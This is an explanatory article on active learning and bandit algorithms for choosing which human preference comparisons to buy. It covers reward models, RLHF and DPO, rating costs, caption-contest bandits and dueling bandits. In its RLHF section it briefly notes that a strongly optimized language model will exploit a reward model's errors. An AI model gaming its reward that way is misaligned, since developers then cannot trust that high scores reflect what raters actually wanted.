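# Active learning and bandit methods for collecting human preference data

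## What does a human comparison tell a model, and what does it cost?

Active learning and bandit algorithms use the data collected so far to decide which data to collect next. Researchers who train language models and robots use them to choose which outputs to show raters, who say which of two outputs is better or give each a score. Raters' time costs money, and a large project can use hundreds of thousands of their judgements, so it may be cheaper to ask only the questions whose answers will change something.

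The reliance on raters comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Somebody has to write the formula for that reward, but nobody knows how to write one for a household robot or a helpful conversation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern approach to two groups that independently proposed in 2011 that a program could infer its objective from people's preferences between behaviours. People can instead demonstrate the task, but they have to be good at it, the program struggles to outperform them, and people often do not act as they would want a machine to act. Comparison requires less skill, because a rater can pick the better of two sonnets without being able to write a good one.

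### From a choice to a score

To collect a preference label, a developer shows a rater one prompt and two responses, A and B, and records which the rater prefers. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual rating scales. Some have five steps, from A much better to B much better, with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used eight steps, which rules out ties. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which response the rater preferred. This binary label only compares the two responses, so the preferred one may still be wrong.

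A reward model turns many such answers into a score for any response, including responses that nobody has rated. Developers usually build one from a pretrained language model by removing the final layer, which predicts the next word, and putting in a layer that outputs one number. To connect these numbers with raters' choices they assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

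P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 0.8 and σ(0.8) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)) = 1/1.449 ≈ 0.69, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer A 69% of the time. Scores of 101.0 and 100.2 give the same 69%, because only the difference between scores affects the prediction. Comparisons therefore can't determine the absolute level of a score, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians.

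Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Each label adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that label. In the example, a label for A adds 0.37 and a label for B adds 1.17. The adjustment to the score gap is proportional to 0.31 for a label for A and 0.69 for a label for B. A label that the model already gave a high probability changes the gap little, which suggests that some labels are more useful than others.

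Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, since the reward model is imperfect and a language model under strong optimization will find its errors. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Its inventors noticed that the best solution to the penalized problem has a known form, in which the score of a response equals a constant β times the logarithm of a ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The ratio is the probability of the response under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. In a comparison of two responses to one prompt the extra term cancels. DPO can therefore put the log-ratios straight into the Bradley–Terry formula:

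P(A beats B) = σ(β × [log-ratio of A − log-ratio of B]).

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made A about 20 times as likely as before (a log-ratio of 3) and B about 148 times less likely (a log-ratio of −5). The difference is 8, multiplying by β gives 0.8, and the implied chance that A wins is again 69%. RLHF and DPO train the model differently, but both start from the same records of prompt, winner and loser, so both require deciding which records to buy.

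### Choosing what to ask

In the simplest approach, the developer draws prompts at random, samples two responses to each from the current model, sends every pair to raters and trains once on the results. Some of the money spent on raters is wasted because the two responses barely differ. Lambert reproduces an example in which ChatGPT offered a choice between two responses with almost identical content. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled a very large preference dataset from public sources and found pairs in which both responses asked the user for clarification and differed only in phrasing. They discarded pairs for which raters could not determine a preference.

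The adaptive alternative is a loop:

1. Draw a set of prompts and generate several candidate responses to each.
2. Score the possible comparisons with a selection rule, a formula that estimates how useful each label would be. (The literature calls it an acquisition function.)
3. Send the highest-scoring comparisons to raters.
4. Refit the reward model, or the language model itself under DPO, on all the labels so far.
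5. Return to the first step with the updated model, until the money runs out or the gains do.

The Skywork project ran a version of this for eight rounds. In each round, the team tested its current reward model on pairs that people had labelled, then searched a pool of unverified pairs for ones similar to those the model got wrong or was unsure about. The team retrieved eight neighbours for each pair the model got wrong, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, for each pair it got right with confidence p. This meant three neighbours at 69% confidence and one at 90%. Language models then labelled most of the new pairs, using human-labelled examples as a guide. The project is therefore better evidence that such a loop can run at scale than that it saves human labels.

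A developer running the loop can choose the prompt, the two candidate responses to compare, the rater, and when to stop. The choice of prompt matters because a model may already handle recipes well and tax questions badly. Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that choose the comparison and the rater together, assuming that some raters' choices follow the underlying scores more closely than others'. For datasets like their own, Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest stopping when another million curated pairs adds less than about 0.3 points to the average benchmark score.

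In active learning, the learning algorithm chooses which examples people label next. Truong's Stanford lecture slides, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, distinguish two arrangements. In one, the algorithm searches a large pool of unlabelled examples for the best one to have labelled. In the other, examples arrive one at a time, and the algorithm either requests a label for each one or skips it. The aim in both is to train an accurate model with few labels. The examples themselves need not be good, so a comparison between two terrible responses can be very useful if it corrects the reward model.

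A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options whose value the chooser learns only by trying them. The name comes from slot machines, and researchers call the options arms. With ten candidate responses and money for fifty ratings, giving each response five ratings would waste many on clearly bad ones, while giving every rating to the early leader risks missing a better response whose first ratings happened to be low. Bandit algorithms manage this trade-off, many of them by using confidence bounds, which are limits that hold for an unknown value with a stated probability. Researchers often judge the algorithms by regret, the total value lost by choosing options other than the best. RLHF becomes a bandit problem if one treats each prompt as a separate situation and each response as an arm, a simplification that Liu, Shi and Sun report in many methods. Active learning is designed to produce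 an accurate model, and bandit methods to produce a good choice. Someone collecting preference labels usually wants some of each, because the reward model should be accurate about the responses a better language model would give.

### Not knowing and not agreeing

Any selection rule has to separate two sources of uncertainty about which option a rater will prefer. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would remove. The rest comes from disagreement or noise among raters and would remain however many labels the developer bought.

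Suppose 1,000 raters have compared responses A and B and split 500 to 500. The estimated chance that a rater prefers A is 50%, give or take about three percentage points, and one more vote shifts it by a twentieth of a point. For a pair with no votes, the estimate is also 50% if every value from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, but a single vote for A raises it to 67%. A rule that looks for predictions near 50% would rank these two pairs equally and could use the whole labeling budget on the first. Even a vote on the second pair may teach the model little, because labels on thousands of similar pairs may already have settled the estimate. In this example, the vote counts show how uncertain each estimate is. A neural network keeps no such counts, so its epistemic uncertainty has to be estimated by other means.

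Human comparisons are very noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden, and preferred the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. As a rough guide, that is the rate to expect if each person picks their usual favourite four times in five. Agreement between different people is no better. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two of the paper's researchers each labelled the same 50 comparisons for two tasks. They agreed on 80% when judging helpfulness and 60% when judging summaries, compared with about 50% expected by chance. These samples are tiny, but the two rates fall on either side of the 63% that Anthropic's researchers reported in 2022 for their own helpfulness data.

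### What a label costs

Published prices for one comparison run from ten cents to tens of dollars, depending mostly on who the rater is and how long the judgement takes.

Short questions answered by ordinary crowd workers cost the least. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid for 5,000 hate-speech labels through the platform Prolific at £9 an hour, or 8.3 cents per label, including a platform fee that added a third to the workers' pay. Those workers classified single comments, and comparing two long responses takes longer. For preference data, Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 to $1.55 per example. They divided crowd workers' pay in a 2022 project by the number of examples, so the figure estimates the cost of replication and is not a current quotation. Liu, Zeng and colleagues give a lower range, $0.10 to $0.70 a pair, for judgements that took between ten seconds and five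 minutes, but their raters were a trained team of fewer than twenty and some of the authors worked unpaid. Asking for reasons raises the price. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) paid about €15 an hour for code comparisons with a rationale and expected six an hour, or €2.50 a pair.

Bad answers raise these figures. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people interpret the word "they", paid crowd workers $40.98 per 100 answers but $93.33 per 100 usable ones, because it had to pay for the answers it threw out. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of its 972 preference judgements for failed attention checks and similar faults.

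Experts cost far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report in October, gives advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physics specialists and up to $120 for software engineers. Those are headline offers, but Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, lists an average contracted rate of $90. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks advertisements across platforms. On 4 December 2026, its median rates for law, medicine and finance work open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another.

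The price per label depends on the hourly rate and how long each label takes. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people spent just under a minute on each plain judgement, and about six minutes when they also talked through their reasons afterwards. At those speeds, the hourly rates give the following prices per label, before any platform fee.

| Hourly pay | Plain judgement (57 seconds) | Judgement with spoken reasons (6 minutes) |
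|---|---|---|
| $12 (crowd worker, £9) | $0.19 | $1.20 |
| $90 (Mercor's average) | $1.43 | $9.00 |
| $400 (top advertised rate for attorneys) | $6.33 | $40.00 |

Professional judgements probably take longer than a minute each. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected 1,530 pairwise preferences and 1,539 scores against detailed rubrics from 51 lawyers, and valued their time at a total of $48,500. That is about $16 a judgement, averaged over both kinds. Banerjee and colleagues spent one to two cents per pair to generate the responses and have a language model label them.

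Developers rarely buy labels one at a time. Lambert describes a small data vendor contract that costs about $500,000 and delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks, with a larger share of the early batches eventually discarded. On that schedule, a developer can refit the reward model perhaps five times before the contract ends, so a selection rule has to choose thousands of comparisons at once, before seeing the answers to any of them.

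## How can the best of many options be found with few ratings?

Every week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing* (Mankoff, Nowak and Tánczos, 2017) tests a bandit algorithm on this contest, which was then receiving about 5,000 captions a week. Visitors to a website see a caption under the cartoon, rate it "unfunny", "somewhat funny" or "funny", and go on to another, rating as many as they like. The magazine's editors then choose from the captions with the highest average ratings.

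The cartoon is like a prompt in preference data and the captions are like responses, although raters score captions one at a time instead of comparing two. Each caption is an arm, and the organisers can collect as many ratings of it as they have visitors. The contest is therefore a simple case of best-arm identification, which means finding the best option in as few trials as possible with a stated probability of error. Jamieson and Nowak trace the problem back to the 1950s in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*.

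### How many ratings one average needs

A rating of "unfunny" counts as 0, "somewhat funny" as ½ and "funny" as 1. A caption's true average, μ, is the score it would get if the whole audience rated it. Its observed average is the average of the t ratings collected so far. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two are likely to be, for any independent ratings between 0 and 1.

The derivation is short. Let the total excess be the sum of the t ratings minus tμ. The observed average is too high by ε or more when the total excess is at least tε. For any positive number λ, Markov's inequality puts the probability of that at no more than e^(−λtε) times the expected value of e^(λ × total excess). Independence splits this expected value into t factors, one for each rating, and Hoeffding proved that no factor can exceed e^(λ²/8) when ratings lie between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore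 at most e^(−λtε + tλ²/8). The choice λ = 4ε makes this as small as possible and gives e^(−2tε²). The same limit applies to averages that are too low, so

P(error of ε or more) ≤ 2e^(−2tε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the error probability one is willing to accept, gives the half-width of a confidence interval and the number of ratings it requires:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2t), t = ln(2/δ) / 2ε².

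For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.69. Estimating one caption's average to within 0.05 then takes 738 ratings, while estimating it to within 0.2 takes only 47. At 738 ratings each, 5,000 captions would need 3.7 million ratings. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024), which published eight years of the contest's data, reports that the contest drew about 780,000 ratings a week on average.

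Even 3.7 million ratings would not be enough to trust all the intervals at once, since at 95% confidence each, up to 250 of the 5,000 could be wrong. The chance that at least one interval fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, so dividing δ by 5,000 restores 95% confidence in the whole set. This requires 2,442 ratings per caption, 3.3 times as many as before, because the requirement grows only logarithmically with the number of captions.

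### Checking after every rating

An adaptive procedure repeatedly checks the intervals to decide which caption to show next. The calculation above is valid for one check, made after a number of ratings that the organisers fixed beforehand. Someone who checks after every rating has hundreds of chances to see an interval that misses the true average, and may stop when that happens.

In the University of Washington lecture notes *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits, Pure Exploration*, Agnew and Kaftan (2018) connect this with "p-hacking" in A/B tests, where a company shows two versions of a page to different visitors. They cite a 2015 result that continuously monitoring an ordinary significance test will eventually produce a significant difference by mistake.

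The remedy is an anytime bound, which holds at every number of ratings simultaneously with the stated probability. Agnew and Kaftan construct one by sharing the permitted error among all the looks, with δ/(2t²) for the look after the t-th rating. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 2, the shares add up to less than δ however long the contest runs. Putting each share into Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of

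√(ln(4t²/δ) / 2t).

After 738 ratings this is 0.109 instead of 0.05, and getting down to 0.05 takes about 4,200 ratings. Much of that increase comes from the crude way of dividing up δ. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the largest deviations of a running average shrink in proportion to √(ln ln t / t). Because ln ln t grows extremely slowly (it is 2.6 after a million ratings), a well-designed anytime bound can be much tighter over a long run. Algorithms with "lil" in their names use bounds of this kind.

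### Dropping the captions that cannot win

Successive elimination, which dates from 2002, is the most direct way to use these intervals:

1. Collect one rating for every caption still in the running.
2. Update each caption's average and its anytime interval, using δ divided by the number of captions at the start.
3. Drop every caption whose upper bound has fallen to or below another caption's lower bound.
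4. Repeat until one caption is left.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains its caption's true average throughout. In that case the procedure can't drop the best caption, because that would require another caption to have a true average at least as high.

How long successive elimination keeps an inferior caption depends on the caption's gap, the difference between its true average and that of the best caption. The two captions' intervals separate roughly when each half-width shrinks to half the gap. Half-widths shrink with the square root of the number of ratings, so halving the gap quadruples the ratings needed. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a caption with gap Δ needs 1/Δ² ratings, and the difficulty of the whole contest is the sum of 1/Δ² over the inferior captions. Agnew and Kaftan cite a 2004 proof by Mannor and Tsitsiklis that the number of ratings must grow in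 line with this sum for any algorithm that offers the same guarantee as successive elimination.

Suppose there are 100 captions. The second-best is 0.05 below the best, and the other 98 are 0.3 below the best. The best caption needs as many ratings as the second-best, because telling the two apart requires a narrow confidence interval for each.

| Captions | Gap | Ratings each, adaptive | Adaptive total | Uniform total |
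|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best | – | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Close rival | 0.05 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 98 others | 0.3 | 11 | 1,089 | 39,200 |
| All 100 | | | about 1,900 | 40,000 |

Only two of the 100 captions need 400 ratings, but uniform sampling gives 400 to every caption, for a total of 40,000. If the other 99 captions were all only 0.05 behind the best one, adaptive sampling would also need 40,000 ratings.

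However, 1,900 ratings is too low a figure to budget from. With Agnew and Kaftan's simple anytime interval at 95% confidence, and assuming the observed averages equal the true ones, the same example takes about 93,000 ratings with adaptive sampling and 2.3 million with uniform sampling. The constants and logarithms multiply both totals by about 50, so uniform sampling still takes a little over 20 times as many ratings.

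The real contest resembles the favourable example. On the website's scale from 1 to 3, Zhang and colleagues report an average rating of 1.214 for all captions and 1.824 for each week's top ten. On a scale from 0 to 1, these are 0.11 and 0.41, so the average caption scores about 0.3 below the top ten.

### The leader and its strongest challenger

Successive elimination behaves like uniform sampling until it can drop its first captions. The LUCB procedure (for "lower upper confidence bound"), which Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues published in 2012, concentrates on the likely winners sooner:

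1. Collect one rating for every caption.
2. Find the leader, which is the caption with the highest observed average.
3. Find the strongest challenger, which is the caption with the highest upper bound among the rest.
4. If the leader's lower bound is above the challenger's upper bound, stop and declare the leader the winner.
5. Otherwise collect one more rating for each of the two, update their intervals and return to step 2.

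The challenger need not have the second-highest average. Suppose the leader has an average of 0.60, caption B has 0.55 after 400 ratings, and caption C has 0.45 after only 20. With the plain 95% interval, used here for simplicity, B's upper bound is 0.62 and C's is 0.75. C becomes the challenger because 20 ratings are too few to rule out that it is the funniest of the three. If C's average is still 0.45 after 100 ratings, its upper bound will have fallen to 0.59 and B will become the challenger.

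Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, an older family, collect a rating only for the caption with the highest upper bound. Researchers designed them to minimize regret, so they sample options that already look good more often. Jamieson and Nowak illustrate the difference with two arms. If the only aim is to find the better arm, one should sample both equally, as LUCB does, but UCB would sample the better one far more often. A UCB algorithm can still identify the best arm with a suitable stopping rule. For example, lil'UCB stops when one arm has received a set multiple of all the other arms' samples combined, which was nine in Jamieson and Nowak's experiments.

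They also simulated all three approaches on six arms with true averages evenly spaced from 1 down to 0. Early in the run, UCB and LUCB already sampled the best arm noticeably more than the second-best. Successive elimination removed one arm at a time and gave little indication of which arm was best until late. Theory does not always predict such differences well. Exponential-gap elimination and lil'UCB tie for the best theoretical growth rate in their comparison, but exponential-gap elimination barely improved on sampling all arms equally and stopping when the intervals separated, because its constants are too large.

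### When the money is fixed instead of the confidence

All the procedures so far work with fixed confidence. The organisers choose δ, and the number of ratings depends on how close the captions are. If the best two are almost tied, the procedure may run for a very long time. In the fixed-budget setting, the organisers choose the number of ratings and try to make the chance of error as small as possible. A weekly contest and a contract with a data vendor for a set number of labels are both closer to this setting.

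Sequential halving, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh introduced in 2013, is a simple method for a fixed budget. It divides the budget equally among rounds, spreads each round's share evenly over the remaining captions, and then discards the worse half. Reducing 5,000 captions to one takes 13 rounds, so a budget of 650,000 ratings allows 50,000 per round. Every caption gets 10 ratings in the first round, the best 2,500 get 20 more in the second, and the last two get 25,000 each in the final round. Ten ratings give a very rough measure of a caption's quality, but the best caption only has to finish in the top half to stay in. The method needs no confidence intervals, and it requests ratings in large batches, which suits buyers who can't wait for each answer before choosing the next question.

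*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) proved that a fixed budget can be the easier setting. It can also be harder. Agnew and Kaftan cite a later result that, for any fixed-budget algorithm, there are contests in which not knowing the gaps beforehand multiplies the necessary budget by roughly the logarithm of the number of options.

### Tighter bounds for captions that are rarely funny

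Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even for the most variable ratings possible, an even split between 0 and 1, which has a variance of ¼. Ratings of most captions vary far less. If a caption's true average is 0.05, nearly everyone clicks "unfunny", and the variance can't exceed 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048.

The algorithm that Mankoff and colleagues developed, lil-KLUCB, takes advantage of this. It measures the distance between an observed average x and a possible true average m by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

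D(x, m) = x ln(x/m) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − m)),

and keeps in the interval every m for which D(x, m) is below a threshold that shrinks as ratings accumulate. Near 0 and 1 the divergence rises steeply, so the interval is narrow. For a single look after 100 ratings at 95% confidence, the upper bounds compare as follows.

| Observed average | Hoeffding upper bound | Kullback–Leibler upper bound |
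|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The algorithm otherwise follows LUCB, with anytime versions of these bounds. It also applies the stricter error level, δ divided by the number of rivals, only to the leader's lower bound. The challengers' upper bounds use δ itself, so having more captions adds little to the number of ratings each poor caption needs.

Mankoff and colleagues compared their bound with two Hoeffding-type bounds by running the same UCB algorithm with each. They measured how many samples it took for the true best arm to have one of the five highest observed averages. In simulations with 1,000 arms, the algorithm needed "significantly fewer samples" with the new bound. The paper gives figures of about 20% and 30% for two arrangements of the true averages, but it is unclear whether the number of samples fell by or to those amounts. Arms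 below the median received about 15% and 25% of the samples, compared with half under uniform sampling.

They then resampled real ratings from two contests. In contest 512, where the best caption averaged 0.8, the new bound was markedly better. In contest 558, where the best caption averaged 0.536, the three bounds performed about equally, as expected from the last row of the table. All three methods were adaptive, so these results measure the benefit of a tighter interval, not of adaptive over random selection.

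The live contest has used both UCB and a Kullback–Leibler version of it. Over the 365 contests that Zhang and colleagues analysed, captions in the top 5% received 821 ratings on average, and those in the bottom half received about 85. An even split would have given each of the roughly 6,000 captions in a contest 129 ratings. The bottom half still received about a third of all ratings because it contains so many captions.

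### Finding every caption that is nearly the best

The editors want a list of good captions to choose from, not a single winner. Mason, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Finding All ε-Good Arms in Stochastic Bandits*, argue that this calls for a different objective. Asking for the top 50 fails because the number of good captions varies so much between contests. Only 27 captions came within 20% of the best average in contest 627, while 748 did in contest 651. A fixed pass mark also fails, because a mark of 1.5 out of 3 would admit captions within 30% of the best in contest 627 but only those within 15% in contest 651.

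They propose asking for every caption within a chosen distance of the best, whatever the best turns out to be. The pass mark is then unknown and has to be estimated along with everything else. Their algorithm, (ST)², collects three ratings at each step:

- one for the caption with the highest upper bound, to establish how good the best is and therefore where the pass mark lies;
- one for the caption that seems to pass but has the lowest lower bound;
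- one for the caption that seems to fail but has the highest upper bound.

The method stops when no caption's interval overlaps the uncertainty around the pass mark by more than a small tolerance, which the user can set. Captions near the pass mark now need the most ratings, even if they are far below the best caption.

Mason and colleagues tested this on contest 651, using 9,250 captions with averages estimated from 2.2 million ratings. The score rewarded finding the 46 captions within 10% of the best without including others. Across 600 simulated runs, (ST)² almost matched a version of LUCB that was given the correct number of captions, 46. LUCB did poorly when it was set to find 23 or 92 captions instead. UCB, which the contest was using at the time, also failed to recover the set. An algorithm that is efficient at one task can therefore waste ratings on a very similar one.

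The percentages depend on where the rating scale starts. A caption rated 1.6 is within 20% of one rated 2.0, but on a scale from 0 to 1 the same captions score 0.3 and 0.5, a gap of 40%. The algorithm also supports an absolute distance, which avoids this problem.

### Reusing the ratings to study language models

Mason and colleagues warn that collecting data for one objective can make the data less useful for another. Researchers have nevertheless also used the caption contest as a source of human judgements about humour. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) turned it into three tests for AI models: matching a caption to its cartoon, identifying the winning caption and explaining the joke.

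Zhang and colleagues released the ratings, more than 250 million on 2.2 million captions, and used them to study both judging and writing captions. They found that RLHF and DPO had clear limitations on this creative task. A former *New Yorker* cartoon editor compared captions by Claude 3 Opus, a leading model in early 2024, with people's top-ten captions and preferred the model's 1.6% of the time.

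Fine-tuning a model on crowd ratings made it better at judging captions. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, paired captions from each contest's top ten with captions ranked 1,000 to 1,009 and asked models which was funnier. With prompting alone, GPT-4o chose correctly 67% of the time. Fine-tuning it on 5,580 pairs from 279 contests, along with written explanations of the jokes, raised this to 82.4%. The pairs came from existing ratings, so the training required no new human comparisons. Five experts averaged 78% and the best of them reached 85%, but they judged only 50 such pairs, too few to compare them reliably with the model. On pairs closer in rank (30–39 against 300–309), the model scored 63% and the experts averaged 62%.

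*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) made the test harder by hiding one top-ten caption among several ranked 1,000 to 1,009, and *Anamnesis* (2026), a platform for simulating survey respondents, still uses the task of choosing the funnier caption. A caption ranked 1,000th is better than five-sixths of an average week's entries, so even the wrong answers in these tests are relatively good jokes. Tests using captions from the bottom half would be hard to mark because, with about 85 ratings per caption, Hoeffding's inequality gives each average a margin of error of 0.15 either way, and the average caption scores only 0.11.

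## How does a bandit algorithm learn from answers that only say which of two is better?

Each caption in the contest has its own average rating, but a response with only preference labels does not, because how often it wins depends on which responses it is compared with. A dueling bandit is a bandit problem in which each trial reveals only which of two options won.

The problem comes from research on search engines. In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue and Joachims (2009) wanted to find the best ranker, the formula that orders search results. Clicks are a poor measure of a single ranker's quality because people tend to click on whatever is near the top. But an engine can mix two rankers' results into one list and count which ranker's results get more clicks, and earlier experiments had shown that this comparison is reliable. Yue and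 Joachims wanted to learn from such comparisons while showing users as few bad results as possible.

### What "best" means when options only meet in pairs

The preference matrix holds the probability that each option beats each of the others. The learner has to estimate these probabilities. Suppose the matrix for three responses to one prompt is as follows.

| | against A | against B | against C |
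|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| B wins | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| C wins | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The two entries for a pair add up to 1, so three options have three unknown probabilities. A hundred options have 4,950.

Response A is the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other option more than half the time. Response B is the Borda winner, meaning it has the highest average chance of beating the others (0.60, compared with 0.575 for A). The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow the two winners to differ in this way. Under that model, A must have a higher score than B because it beats B more than half the time, so A would also have to beat C more often than B does.

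Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, give two reasons for looking for the Condorcet winner rather than the Borda winner. First, if users prefer A to B, it hardly matters how the two do against C. Second, finding the Borda winner requires no new method, because an ordinary bandit algorithm such as UCB can do it by comparing each option with a randomly drawn opponent and counting a win as a reward of 1.

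A Condorcet winner may not exist, even if every rater is consistent. Suppose 40% of raters rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, 40% rank them B, C, A, and 20% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so no response beats both of the others.

The Copeland winner is the option that beats the largest number of others. At least one always exists, but in this cycle each response beats exactly one other, so all three tie. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) also objects that a Copeland winner can lose to an option that is not one, and that adding exact copies of an option can change the set of winners. It instead recommends the von Neumann winner, a lottery over options that beats or ties with each individual option. For the cycle above, the lottery picks A 60% of the time and B and C 20%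 each, while the Borda winner is still B.

Zoghi and colleagues looked for cycles among 64 rankers, using 4,000 simulated comparisons of each pair. The larger the subset of rankers, the less likely a single order was to fit all its pairs. But at every size, more than 97% of subsets had a Condorcet winner, a ranker that beats each of the others in pairwise comparison. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015), however, calls the assumption that such a winner exists too restrictive in practice. A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula can't represent a cycle, because it gives each response a single score.

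### Relative Upper Confidence Bound

The algorithm of Zoghi and colleagues, RUCB for short, applies confidence bounds to the entries of the preference matrix. If option i has won w of its n comparisons with option j by round t, its upper bound against j is

u(i, j) = w/n + √(α ln t / n),

where α is a constant slightly above ½. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the upper bound for every option against every other, and set each option's bound against itself to ½.
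2. Keep the options whose upper bounds against all others are at least ½, and pick one of them at random as the champion. If there are none, pick any option at random.
3. Choose as challenger the option with the highest upper bound against the champion. The champion itself is eligible, with its bound of ½.
4. Ask a rater to compare the two and record the answer.

Suppose raters have made 100 pairwise comparisons of the three responses in the table, and the observed win rates happen to match the true ones. A has won 30 of 50 against B and 11 of 20 against C, and B has won 24 of 30 against C. With α at 0.51, as in Zoghi and colleagues' experiments, the upper bounds are as follows.

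| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1.08 |
| C | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

C can't be the champion, because even its optimistic chance of beating B is below ½. A and B both qualify. If RUCB picks A as champion, the challenger is C, because its optimistic chance of beating A is 0.79, compared with 0.62 for B. C has lost heavily to B, but 20 comparisons with A are too few to show that it loses to A as well. If RUCB picks B as champion, the challenger is A.

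As comparisons accumulate, the bounds of B and C against A both fall below ½. RUCB then picks A as both champion and challenger, which for a search engine means showing only the best ranker's results. Reaching this point takes many comparisons when the options are close. If the observed rates stayed the same until round 3,000, A would need about 410 comparisons with B and 1,630 with C before RUCB compared it with itself.

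Regret in a round is the average margin by which the Condorcet winner beats the two options shown, where the margin is its chance of winning minus ½. Comparing B with C gives a regret of (0.10 + 0.05)/2 = 0.075, comparing A with C gives 0.025, and comparing A with itself gives zero. Some researchers use weak regret, which counts only the better of the two options and is therefore zero whenever the Condorcet winner is shown.

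Zoghi and colleagues proved that RUCB's total expected regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds if a Condorcet winner exists. The logarithm only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Their bound has a term for every pair of options, so it is of order K² log T for K options and T rounds. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) cites a later proof that RUCB achieves O(K log T). No algorithm can beat that rate by more than a constant factor.

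In simulations with 16, 32 and 64 rankers, RUCB accumulated between a fifth and a tenth of the regret of Condorcet SAVAGE, which compares random pairs and drops an option once another has clearly beaten it. RUCB also reached higher accuracy in about 20% of the time Condorcet SAVAGE took. The simulated users clicked according to a model fitted to relevance labels, so the test did not measure how reliable real clicks are.

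### Double Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling replaces the optimistic bound with a set of values drawn at random from its current probability distribution, and acts as if those values were true. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) uses two independent sets of draws each round, one to choose each option in the comparison.

The beliefs about a pair follow a beta distribution, which describes an unknown probability after a number of wins and losses. If A has won 30 of 50 comparisons with B, the distribution is Beta(31, 21). Its mean is 0.60 and most of its draws fall between 0.46 and 0.73. The steps are:

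1. Use upper bounds like RUCB's to count how many rivals each option might beat. Keep the options with the highest count.
2. Draw a win probability for every pair. Of the options kept, choose the one that beats the most rivals according to these draws.
3. Make fresh draws for every option against the one just chosen, which itself enters with exactly ½. Choose the highest, leaving out options that already beat the first choice with confidence.
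4. Ask a rater to compare the two and add the answer to the counts.

With the same 100 comparisons as before, the first step keeps A and B. Suppose the draws favour A over both rivals, so A is the first choice. In the fresh draws, B's chance of beating A is below ½ about 92% of the time, and C's is below ½ about 67% of the time. Both are below ½ about 61% of the time, and the algorithm then compares A with itself. RUCB with A as champion would certainly have compared A with C. Thompson sampling therefore starts exploiting a probable winner much earlier, but it still tests the rivals sometimes.

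The upper bounds in the first step keep the algorithm from continuing to choose an option that beats most rivals but loses to the true winner. Wu and Liu describe a Condorcet winner that beats every rival by only 50.1% to 49.9%, and a second option that loses to it but always beats the rest. Random draws would often show the winner losing to several rivals, so the second option would appear to beat more of them. Without the bounds, it could remain the first choice for a long time. Once enough comparisons have shown that it loses to the true winner, the bounds exclude it.

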